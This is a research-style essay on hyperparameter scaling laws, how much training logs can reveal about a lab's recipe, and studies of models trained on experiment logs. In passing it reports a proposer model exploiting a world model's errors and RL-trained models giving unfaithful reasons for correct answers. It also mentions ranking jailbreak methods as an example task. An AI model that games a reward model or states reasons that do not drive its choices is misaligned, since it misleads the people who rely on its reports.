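If a set of logs fits several rules equally well, no language model, person or statistics program can tell from the logs alone which rule is right. So before asking what a model could infer from a laboratory's logs, it helps to know how far the logs narrow down the possible rules.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 3,700 language models with different settings, which took nearly a million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips. They condensed the results into a recipe for two settings, the Step Law:

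$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the best peak learning rate, $N$ is the number of weights in the network (leaving out those that encode its vocabulary), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $B$ is the best batch size, meaning the number of tokens the model processes between one adjustment of its weights and the next. For a model with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training data,

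$$\eta = 1.79 \times (10^{9})^{-0.713} \times (10^{11})^{0.307} \approx 0.0016,$$

and the best batch size is about 1.1 million tokens. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies the learning rate by $2^{-0.713}$, or about 0.61. The halving rule is a formula of the same kind. Doubling the width of a network without adding layers makes $N$ roughly four times as large, so the halving rule corresponds to an exponent of −0.5.

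### From single runs to a formula

Each run in this project had one learning rate, one batch size and one final loss, so a reader needs a whole sweep to tell which learning rate is best. In the imaginary sweep around Run 0417, learning rates of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.002 gave losses of 2.83, 2.79 and 2.86. A parabola through these three points, with the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, has its lowest point at 0.00091.

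Noise in the losses shifts the estimated optimum. If the first loss had been 2.81 instead of 2.83, the estimate would have been 0.00082. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so a small error in one loss can move the estimate quite far.

A sweep therefore gives one uncertain estimate, for one model size and one amount of data. Li and colleagues trained 120 models to locate the optimum for 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. To get the exponents, they needed many such optima. They took logarithms, which turns the formula for the learning rate into

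$$\ln \eta = \ln c + \alpha \ln N + \beta \ln D,$$

so that the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are slopes. This fit used 1,912 runs, covering seven model sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights and five amounts of data from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. They kept the case with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens out of the fit as a test. There, the settings from the formula gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest they found.

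### How many runs it takes

The coins in *Connecting the Dots* are a simpler case of the same problem. After $n$ flips of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the share of heads typically differs from $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To tell a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin with 90% reliability, you need a cut-off that is 1.28 of these typical errors away from both values:

$$\frac{1.28\left(\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}\right)}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.1, \qquad n \approx 121.$$

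The exact calculation in *Connecting the Dots* gives 122 flips, or 200 for 95% reliability. These are minimums for any model or method. Telling 0.7 from 0.75 takes about 520 flips, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

The exponent in a recipe follows similar arithmetic. Its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is approximately

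$$\text{SE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}\; s}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of sweeps, $\sigma$ is the noise in the logarithm of each best learning rate, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $\ln N$ across the sweeps. The formula assumes that model size and the amount of data vary independently.

Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, published enough detail to work this out. They based their main fit on 25 sweeps, with 815 runs in total, on tiny models of about 0.26 million to 2 million weights. Their best learning rates have a noise of about 0.21 around the fitted line, and the spread of $\ln N$ is about 0.75, so

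$$\text{SE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{0.21}{\sqrt{25} \times 0.75} = 0.056.$$

The estimated exponent was −0.508 ± 0.11 (two standard errors). This is precise enough to rule out the Step Law's −0.713 for these models, but not to distinguish −0.50 from −0.55. Distinguishing those two values with 90% reliability would take about 200 sweeps, or roughly 6,700 runs.

Widening the range of sizes helps more than adding sweeps. With three times the spread on a log scale, about 23 sweeps would be enough. But the sizes would then cover a 500-fold range instead of an eightfold one, and the same rule might not hold throughout. When Romanyukov and colleagues applied the Step Law to their tiny models, it typically gave a learning rate four times too high.

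Even specialists can misjudge how much a set of runs determines. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to the amount of computing. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found a standard error of 0.018. A range as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the team's lead authors later explained that their fitting program had stopped too early.

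The number of runs needed also depends on how hard it is to find good settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to find the law by which loss falls as models grow. They found no usable law with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, so four random runs would all miss that range 72% of the time. At 134 million weights, 28.1% came that close.

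Fewer runs may be enough if only two settings vary. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) derives a rule for learning rate and batch size from runs at four model sizes, with 12 combinations of the two settings at each size. At 5 billion weights, though, this rule gives a batch size more than a third larger than an earlier rule does.

A rival may not need to know the exponent precisely. If it is off by 0.056, extrapolating to a model 100 times larger puts the learning rate off by about 29%. Li and colleagues found that the loss stays close to its minimum across a region around the best settings, so an error of this size may raise the loss only slightly. Logs can therefore determine a recipe that works even if they don't determine the exact exponent.

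### Settings that never vary

More runs don't help determine the best value of a setting that is the same in all of them. Li and colleagues set weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each training step, to 0.1 in every run. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, concluded that the best weight decay should fall as the amount of data grows and rise as the model grows. Nobody could discover this from Li and colleagues' logs, because they contain no evidence about other values.

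The constant setting also makes it harder to interpret the learning rate. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, updates the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,u_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $u_t$ is the direction of the step. If $\lambda$ never changes, doubling the learning rate doubles both the step and the shrinkage, and the logs can't show which of the two changed the loss. This is an example of confounding, where two possible causes always change together. *Power Lines* (2025) describes a proposal to adjust the weight decay instead of the learning rate as the amount of data grows, which looks quite different as a recipe.

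A fixed setting can even lead to the wrong rule. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to computing raised to the power of 0.88. The DeepMind team put the exponent at about 0.5. With ten times the computing, the best model would be 7.6 times as large under the first rule and 3.2 times as large under the second.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approximately reproduced the OpenAI result and then changed one thing at a time. On one dataset, the exponent started at 0.835. It fell to 0.706 when they counted the last layer's computation, and to 0.602 when they shortened the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. The original warm-up was the same length for every model, which was too long for the small ones and made them need more data.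 Tuning the optimiser separately for each size brought the exponent to 0.497. A careful reader of the original logs could have made the first correction, which only changes how computation is counted, but the other two needed new runs.

Model size and the amount of data can also be confounded. Suppose a laboratory always trains on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio DeepMind used for its Chinchilla model. Then $D = 20N$, and the Step Law becomes

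$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}(20N)^{0.307} \approx 4.5\,N^{-0.406}.$$

A reader could work out from the laboratory's logs that the two exponents sum to −0.406, but any pair with that sum would fit the logs equally well. The reader therefore couldn't tell what to do with a small model and a lot of data.

This may partly explain why published rules disagree. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted a similar formula to models with 47 million to 983 million weights, and Porian and colleagues fitted one only at 20 tokens per weight.

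| Source | Exponent on $N$ | Exponent on $D$ | Combined, at a fixed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −0.713 | 0.307 | −0.41 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | −0.417 | 0.086 | −0.33 |
| Porian and colleagues | not separated | not separated | −0.36 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | −0.508 | 0.238 | −0.27 |

The combined exponents are closer together than the separate exponents on $N$. The comparison is rough because the four groups used different data and training set-ups, and didn't all count weights the same way. The first three rules also give different learning rates for 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens: 0.0010, 0.0005 and 0.0021.

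Even the direction of an effect can depend on what else varied. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate rises slightly with the amount of data if you also tune the batch size, but falls if you keep it fixed. They suggest that more data favours larger batches, which allow higher learning rates. The logs of a laboratory that never changed its batch size would support only the second rule. There may also be no single best recipe. According to *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026), many ways of scaling the settings are close to optimal when you tune learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each step carries over from earlier ones) together.

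### Choices that nobody explained

Researchers don't choose settings at random. If an engineer switches to a low learning rate only after a run becomes unstable, low learning rates will appear mostly in difficult runs with poor results. A reader of the logs might then conclude that low learning rates cause high losses.

Chemists' records have the same problem. *Which Reaction Conditions Work on Drug-Like Molecules?* draws general advice from 66,000 experiments at the drug company Roche, most of them on reactions where a chemist's first attempt had failed. The easy reactions that standard conditions can handle are mostly missing, so those conditions look worse in the records than they are. The chemists also passed over some reagents because they were expensive or hard to get.

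Logs often omit the reasons for a choice. Ajroldi and colleagues note that teams often choose a batch size to make full use of their hardware. If an entry lists a batch size of 4 million tokens, a reader can't tell whether the team chose it because it gave the lowest loss or only because it used the hardware fully. Agents that fill in a "Motivation" heading for every run would remove some of this ambiguity.

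Failures can be missing too. According to *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation*, reaction datasets systematically leave out failed attempts and details such as how chemists mixed the ingredients. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* points out that Reaxys, a large database of chemical reactions, typically keeps only the conditions with the highest yield, so users can't compare them with the alternatives. A laboratory that deleted its failed runs would have the same gap in its logs.

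### Habits and causal rules

A research recipe can be a habit, which is what the laboratory always does, or a causal rule, which covers what works, when and why. Habits are far easier to read from logs. Suppose a laboratory sets the learning rate of every run by the Step Law. For two runs on 100 billion tokens, one with 1 billion weights and one with 2 billion, the logs would list learning rates of 0.001633 and 0.000996. The exponent on $N$ is then

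$$\frac{\ln(0.000996 / 0.001633)}{\ln 2} \approx -0.713.$$

A third run with a different amount of data gives the exponent on $D$. So three logs are enough to recover a formula that took 1,912 runs to discover, and the reader doesn't need the losses. There is no noise to average out, because the formula produced the settings.

But these logs provide no evidence that the formula is good. Every run followed it, so the logs don't show what a higher or lower learning rate would have done. The laboratory might have tested the formula thoroughly, copied it from a paper or kept it out of inertia. To learn how the learning rate affects results, a reader needs runs that depart from the formula, under enough different conditions to show where it stops working.

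Models trained on chemists' records have mostly learned the chemists' habits. Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022) trained models on laboratory notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca to predict which chemicals to add for one common type of reaction (*Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*). The models' top three suggestions included the recorded choice about 90% of the time, but the chemists' preferences changed over the years, so the models would need regular retraining. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* explains that models which predict conditions directly tend to predict the most common ones without accounting for yield, although the best conditions are often unusual. *Predictive chemistry* reports an argument that noise and bias in published data can prevent a model from doing better than recommending the most popular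 conditions.

A rival could still benefit from copying a successful laboratory's habits. The laboratory has probably tested many of them, even if the tests are not in the logs, and a rival with similar models and data could use them without understanding why they work. The habits would be more likely to fail in a different set-up, just as the Step Law is more likely to fail on tiny models.

AI laboratories probably reveal more causal rules in their logs than chemists do in their notebooks, because they run sweeps to find out what a setting does. A developer that wanted to limit what a model could learn from its logs might leave out the sweeps and train the model only on logs of the main runs. That would remove most of the evidence about why the recipe works, but the settings of the main runs would still reveal the recipe.

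## What do models learn when they are trained on experiment logs?

Several research groups have trained language models on experiment logs or published results. Early examples were Google's OptFormer and OmniPred, which learned from records of tuning experiments. The newer models make useful predictions, but it is often hard to tell what they have learned. A model might predict the loss of Run 0417 because it has learned the halving rule, or because it has memorised the neighbouring runs and interpolates between them. Interpolation would be little help to somebody training a network of a different width.

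### Predicting what a program will print

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, with 4 billion weights, to predict what a machine learning program will print when it runs. AI agents had written the programs for 17 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The competitions included identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The training data was 497,056 programs and their output, which includes progress messages, any error message, and the program's score on data it had set aside for testing. To predict a new program's output, the model reads the code, a list of the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit.

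The prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, as judged by another language model. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 41.1%, even though it could reason at length before predicting.

Part of this advantage comes from knowing the competitions. Ko and colleagues built several baselines that look up answers in the training data without using a model. One predicts the median score of earlier programs for the same competition. It came within 5% of the real score 55.2% of the time, compared with 78.1% for MLE-World and 18.6% for DeepSeek, which closes more than half of the gap between the two models. Another copies the record of the most similar program. It matched the printed output only 28% of the time, because changing one line of code can cause a different error. MLE-World must therefore have learned something about how code leads to output.

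Much of what MLE-World learned seems to be about bugs. More than half of the training programs crashed, and it correctly predicted every syntax error in the test. It was less useful for telling good programs from mediocre ones. At each of 153 points in an agent's work, the researchers had the agent write four programs and used the predictions to choose one. Avoiding programs that MLE-World expected to fail raised the average result from the 11th to the 16th percentile of the competition leaderboards. Picking the best predicted score among the rest added only 0.7 points, within the margin of error. Running all four programs and keeping the best added only another 2.7 points, however, so there wasn't much left to gain.

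The test programs were new, but they came from the same 17 competitions as the training programs. Ko and colleagues chose this setup because an agent writes hundreds of programs for one competition and can use a prediction of how the next program will do. On three competitions left out of training, MLE-World's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 37 percentage points to 11, and DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error. Most of these programs failed too, so the result mainly shows that some knowledge of bugs carries over to new competitions.

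These tests score the predicted output, so they don't show whether MLE-World could explain why one design beats another. Asking it to explain might not show this either, because, like the models fine-tuned on Parity Learning, it might have trouble giving any kind of answer other than the kind it was trained to give.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

The logs in Tea Leaves, a benchmark built by Zhao and colleagues, are closer to those of an AI laboratory. The benchmark contains 682 public language-model training runs. A forecaster sees a run's settings, a description, excerpts from the code and the first 20% of the run's curve, then predicts the curve at eight later points.

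Zhao and colleagues compare each forecast with the simplest one possible, which is that the curve will stay at its last observed value:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average error of repeating the last value}}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast only as accurate as repeating the last value has a skill of 0. Run 0417, for example, had a loss of 3.31 at 20% of the run, 2.94 at 60% and 2.79 at the end. Repeating 3.31 gives errors of 0.37 and 0.52, or 0.445 on average. If a model forecasts 3.05 and 2.95, its errors are 0.11 and 0.16, or 0.135 on average, so its skill is 1 − 0.135/0.445, or about 0.70. To combine several runs, the researchers take the geometric mean of the error ratios before subtracting from 1, so that one run with a very large loss can't dominate the score.

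They also fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on public logs. The table compares the version with 9 billion weights, which was given descriptions of the runs, with a general-purpose model from OpenAI and with LC-PFN, a program that extrapolates curves without any other information about the experiment.

| Forecaster | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
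| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on 918 runs | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, trained on 8,727 runs | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.32 |

After training on the larger collection of logs, the small model matched the best general-purpose models on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning. Even a version with 2 billion weights, trained on 918 runs in little more than an hour on one chip, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on these curves.

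This is weaker evidence of knowledge about settings than it seems, because most of the rest of a loss curve can be predicted from its beginning. LC-PFN is never given a learning rate and does nearly as well. Claude Opus 5 had higher skill with the curve alone (0.71) than with the curve plus the settings, description and code (0.65).

Some of the 918 training runs may also have been related to test runs. By a broad definition, about half were, though often only through a general family name. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried the version with 2 billion weights on 129 later runs by people whose work was not in the training data. Its skill was 0.72, almost as high as the 0.74 of the best general-purpose models. The best forecaster, at 0.76, was a program that combines hundreds of decision trees. It had also learned from past runs, but it works only with numbers and can't state a rule.

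### Why more logs made some forecasts worse

In reinforcement learning, the logs mostly track the reward, which jumps around much more than a loss. None of the trained models in the main comparison beat the method of repeating the last value, and the larger collection made the forecasts worse. Without descriptions of the runs, the 9-billion-weight model's skill fell from −0.08 to −0.64. (These scores cover only 82 test runs, compared with up to 133 for the other forecasters.)

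The likely cause is the mix of logs. About 40% of the 918 runs used reinforcement learning, but only about 8% of the 8,727 did, because most of the added runs were pretraining. A model trained mostly on smooth, falling losses may learn to expect the same steady progress everywhere. A later model trained on 8,691 runs did have some skill on rewards, at 0.22, but the researchers measured this on a development set, not on the benchmark's test runs.

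A model trained on a laboratory's logs might therefore learn a lot about pretraining and very little about reinforcement learning. If the most valuable part of the recipe concerned rewards, the model might forecast losses very accurately and still have learned almost nothing about that part.

### Neighbours or rules?

A trained model's apparent skill depends heavily on what researchers leave out of its training data. Zhao and colleagues showed this with NCPL, a predictor that takes a run's settings as numbers. NCPL had a skill of 0.79 on loss curves, better than any general-purpose model in the comparison, when its training data included other runs from the same sweep as the test run. Its skill fell to 0.28 when they removed all runs from such sweeps.

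The true drop is probably smaller. For three of the five sources of test runs, the researchers trained two versions of NCPL on identical data, and their errors differed by chance. Averaging the errors of each pair raises the lower figure to 0.37, which is still less than half of 0.79.

An even simpler method shows that the high score requires little understanding. It finds the five past runs whose curves began most like the new run's and averages how those curves continued. Its overall skill was 0.85 when it could use runs from the same sweep and 0.57 when it could not. With those runs available, it reached 0.98 on one source, where all 100 test runs came from a single sweep.

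If the training data contains runs at learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.002, a model can predict the result of a run at 0.001 by interpolating, so a correct prediction doesn't show that it has learned the halving rule. A better test would leave every run at width 4,096 out of the training data and ask for the best learning rate at that width. A model that had learned the rule would answer 0.0005, while one that relied on neighbouring runs would have none at that width and might choose the value that was best at width 2,048.

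Similar runs also help when they are in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, excluding runs from the same sweep. This cut its error on loss curves by 39%. With only 17 runs in the database, the reduction was 10%, which could be chance. Three random runs from the full database made almost no difference. In another version, which found similar runs by keyword, the reduction was 42% when runs from the same sweep were excluded and 81% when they were allowed.

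Command of language was not essential here. Given the settings and the same three neighbours, the curve-fitting program FT-PFN did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with a skill of 0.82 compared with 0.80.

### Knowing what a setting does

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowing a component of training, such as an optimiser. A model may be able to describe it, implement it in code, or predict its effect on a run. They regard logs as training data for the third level.

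Stating a research recipe doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A model could explain how an optimiser works, implement it and predict its effect on each run, yet be unable to say when the optimiser helps.

General-purpose models already have some of the third kind of knowledge. When matching settings to curves, the five strongest were right 82% to 86% of the time. But their forecasts showed little of this knowledge. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the first 20% of each curve, had it forecast the rest under both settings, and checked which assignment of settings to curves brought the forecasts closer to the real curves. Its forecasts implied the right match 49% of the time and Claude Opus 5's did 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

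The reason seems to be that a model shown part of a curve mostly continues it. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, swapping the settings moved GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast by only 14% of the real gap between the curves when the model saw part of the curve, compared with 106% when it saw none. A developer who tested only forecasts from partial curves could therefore miss knowledge that would show up in the model's answers to a different question.

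The matching scores have a weakness too, because they depend on having just two options. With four options, no model was right more than 34% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the models seem good at comparing two candidates but poor at judging whether a single setting fits a curve, and stating a rule is more like the second task.

Zhao and colleagues also trained 72 small models. In half of the runs, the code stopped updating the representations of words at step 150, after the part of the curve shown to the forecasters, so the curve couldn't reveal the change. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. However, all 36 pairs involve the same change, so knowing one fact is enough to get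 them all right.

The two models had not trained on these logs, so they must have drawn on general knowledge of machine learning. The experiment with 72 runs also comes close to testing articulation, since the model had to give a numerical estimate of a described change's effect. The experiment could have gone further by having the model state at which learning rates or model sizes the change would stop being harmful.

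### Picking the better idea

Two other groups trained models on published results to predict which of two research ideas will do better on a benchmark. Each model reads descriptions of the two ideas, such as two methods for making a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and let it search for earlier papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 new pairs rose from about 51% to 77%. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea with the pair presented in both orders.

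The same fine-tuning raised the older GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more about recent research. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use concepts it already has. It also suggests that a strong model would learn much more than a weak one from the same laboratory's logs.

The researchers guarded against leaks and shortcuts. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's knowledge ends, and the search tool returned only earlier papers. They added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They also had a language model suggest shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea, and measured accuracy on pairs where each shortcut would give the wrong answer. Accuracy was at least 62% for 255 of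 the 289 shortcuts.

The most convincing check used 33 pairs with unpublished ideas. The system was right on 21, or 63.6%. Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. In a separate comparison on 45 published pairs, the system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five human experts was right on 22.

A much smaller model can learn the task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used leaderboards for language tasks to create 11,488 pairs of research ideas, and fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on most of them. On the rest, Qwen3 8B chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

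As with MLE-World, this lead depended on the test resembling the training data. The test ideas were new, but they were generally ranked on the same leaderboards as ideas in the training data. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis, the main trained versions of Qwen3 scored 41% to 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. The best version scored 67.5% on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, about 10 percentage points below their own fine-tuned system.

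### Reasons that don't explain the choice

In these experiments, a model learned to choose well between two ideas by training on thousands of verdicts such as "the first idea is better". Wen and colleagues also tried training the model to explain its choices. They asked GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning on the training pairs, kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on it. This model was right only 48% of the time, compared with 77% when they trained it on the verdicts alone.

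They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound, because GPT-4.1 did no better than chance before training and sometimes reached the right answer by luck. Their better system, which they describe as a black box, gives a verdict without reasons.

Mule and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, rewarding Qwen3 for writing some reasoning and then choosing correctly. Three versions ended up with an accuracy of 71% to 73% but gave very different kinds of reasons:

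- One gave coherent arguments about the two ideas.
- Another wrote less and less, and often ended up claiming that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.
- The last stopped giving reasons altogether. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each choice.

The first two had the same overall accuracy, 71.35%. A model can therefore choose well while giving worthless reasons, and a good score doesn't show that a model's coherent reasons are the ones behind its choice. Hewitt and colleagues checked descriptions of invented words by putting them in a prompt. Doing the same with the reasons would at least show whether they contain useful information.

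Even good reasons of this kind would not be a recipe, because they explain only why one idea beats another on one benchmark. Nobody in this experiment had to say what the winning ideas have in common. Still, this is the closest these studies come to having a model put what it has learned into words. In their other tests, the model gives a number, a program's output or a choice.

### What predictions are worth on their own

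A model that predicts well can save a laboratory a lot of computing even if it never states a rule. Ko and colleagues let an agent use MLE-World's predictions and run a program only when the prediction was uncertain or better than the best score so far. The agent's average result rose from the 45th to the 55th percentile of the leaderboards, and its time spent running programs fell from 9.9 hours to 5.7. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because they come from the best of several ways of using the predictions, but other ways helped too.

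Zhao and colleagues replayed ten old pretraining sweeps, using GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run from each to continue past 20% of training. On average, the chosen run's final loss exceeded the lowest in its sweep by less than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs. Stopping the other runs at 20% would have used about a third of the computing needed to finish every run.

Predictions can also teach another model to propose better experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3.8 27B to propose changes to the way language models train. They first fine-tuned it on 300 proposals from past experiments. This made its proposals worse for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. On average, the proposals raised the error by 0.008 bits per byte before fine-tuning and by 0.012 after. When the model was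 fine-tuned only on proposals that had worked, the average increase was 0.023. The model had probably learned what people tend to propose rather than what would help in a new set-up.

They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each proposal according to the gain a research world model predicted for it. The trained model's proposals lowered the error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte in real runs, compared with 0.0065 for OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, although it won only 57% of direct comparisons. It learned to make better proposals from predicted gains, without being given a rule about what works.

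However, the proposer learns to exploit the world model's mistakes, so Lin and colleagues had to keep running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the world model's records. Without these updates, its rankings eventually became worse than random. A thief with a stolen model would therefore still need to run experiments, particularly when trying kinds of runs that aren't in the logs.

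A thief could also use a model's predictions to work out a rule that the model can't state, much as regression recovered the shoppers' preference weights. If the model can forecast final loss from the settings alone, 15 forecasts, covering five learning rates at each of three widths, could reveal the halving rule. They would have to be quite accurate, since the best two runs in the sweep around Run 0417 differ by only 0.04. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the settings and descriptions, its forecasts ranked groups of 20 runs by final loss with correlations of 0.61 to 0.82. That accuracy is enough to rule out poor settings but probably not to find the best one. A model trained on the laboratory's own sweeps might do better, and a few real runs could identify the best of the remaining settings.

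## Do logs teach a model more in its weights or in its prompt?

If a laboratory puts its logs in prompts instead of training on them, someone who steals the model's weights won't get the logs. Few companies would accept much worse predictions for that protection, so the choice depends largely on which method gives better predictions.

### The same documents in two places

In *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on every task. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues found mostly the opposite in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. Then they tested the model on conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

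Most of the documents used invented words, so the model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. One dataset had 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten documents with different opening phrases. The test question was whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. A second dataset had 69 syllogisms, and a third had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The researchers also reused the invented celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*.

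The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was largest for the celebrities. With the whole dataset in its prompt, Gemini matched nearly every description to the right name. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it always chose the names it had been trained to produce. Prompting also worked much better than fine-tuning on the syllogisms and somewhat better on the comparisons and articles.

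There were exceptions. Putting the articles in the prompt helped very little if they stated only one fact about a category. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on syllogisms with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The prompt also became much less effective when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Laboratory logs are full of internal code names, which might make prompting less effective too.

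Lampinen and colleagues also showed that data augmentation can give fine-tuning the benefits of prompting. They had a model rephrase and reverse each sentence and draw further conclusions from the full dataset. Fine-tuning on the original documents plus these additions worked about as well as putting the documents in the prompt, and in many cases better.

This remedy could expose a laboratory's secret recipe. If a model reads three sweeps and writes down everything that follows from them, it may well state that the best learning rate halves when the width doubles. The next model would then train on a document that states the rule.

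### Why the comparisons disagree

Treutlein and colleagues tested rules behind thousands of examples, while Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested facts. A preliminary experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggests that this difference matters. They invented a procedure that resembles differentiation and turns $35^x \sin x$, for example, into

$$\sin x \cdot 35^x + x^{35}\,\text{meep}(x).$$

With only a few worked examples, Gemini usually did better when they were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Adding more examples to the prompt made little difference, but fine-tuning on more examples steadily improved its results.

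Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more carefully in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, using artificial grammars. They gave 18 open models from 1 to 1,024 strings of symbols that followed a hidden grammar, then checked whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They used the same strings for fine-tuning and in-context learning, and tried several settings of each.

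Fine-tuning was generally better than learning from the prompt at recognising new strings from the same grammar. On strings from a different grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if that grammar was close to the original. Learning from the prompt also depended heavily on the model and on which symbols the strings used. Ghosh and colleagues blame some of the earlier disagreements on unfair comparisons, such as different numbers of examples or too little fine-tuning. But the models they tested had at most 13 billion weights, and larger models were better at learning from the prompt.

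There is also a theoretical limit on how much fine-tuning can add. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure how many bits a set of data saves when a model predicts a new answer. On average,

$$\text{gain} = G^* - \text{storage loss} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

Here $G^*$ is the most that the data could save. The storage loss is the relevant information that the prompt or the weights fail to keep, and the decoding loss is what the model keeps but fails to use. If all the data fit in the prompt, its storage loss is zero, so

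$$\text{gain}_{\text{weights}} - \text{gain}_{\text{prompt}} \le \text{decoding loss}_{\text{prompt}}.$$

Fine-tuning can therefore add at most what the model fails to use from its prompt. As models get better at using long prompts, laboratories gain less from training on logs that fit in the prompt. This limit doesn't apply to a collection too large for the prompt, but a program can select the relevant entries from it, as Zhao and colleagues did when they gave GPT-5.6 Sol three similar past runs.

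### What records in the prompt can do

In their study of research world models, Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on real experiments. They collected 2,653 records from nine environments, and the experiments had taken 171,862 hours of computing on H100 chips. Six environments involved pretraining. The other three were training a model on mathematics, reinforcement learning for code, and making a finished model produce text faster.

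Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from changes that were not in its records, and the score was the rank correlation between the predicted order and the real one. With records from the same environment in the prompt, the average rank correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test on five pretraining environments, the prompt contained 244 records from the other four environments and none from the target. The average rose from 0.628 to 0.729, though for two of the five targets the increase was within the margin of error.

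The table compares these results with two statistical methods that used the same records. The columns cover different sets of environments.

| Predictor | Records from the same environment | Records from other environments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5, records in prompt | 0.77 | 0.73 |

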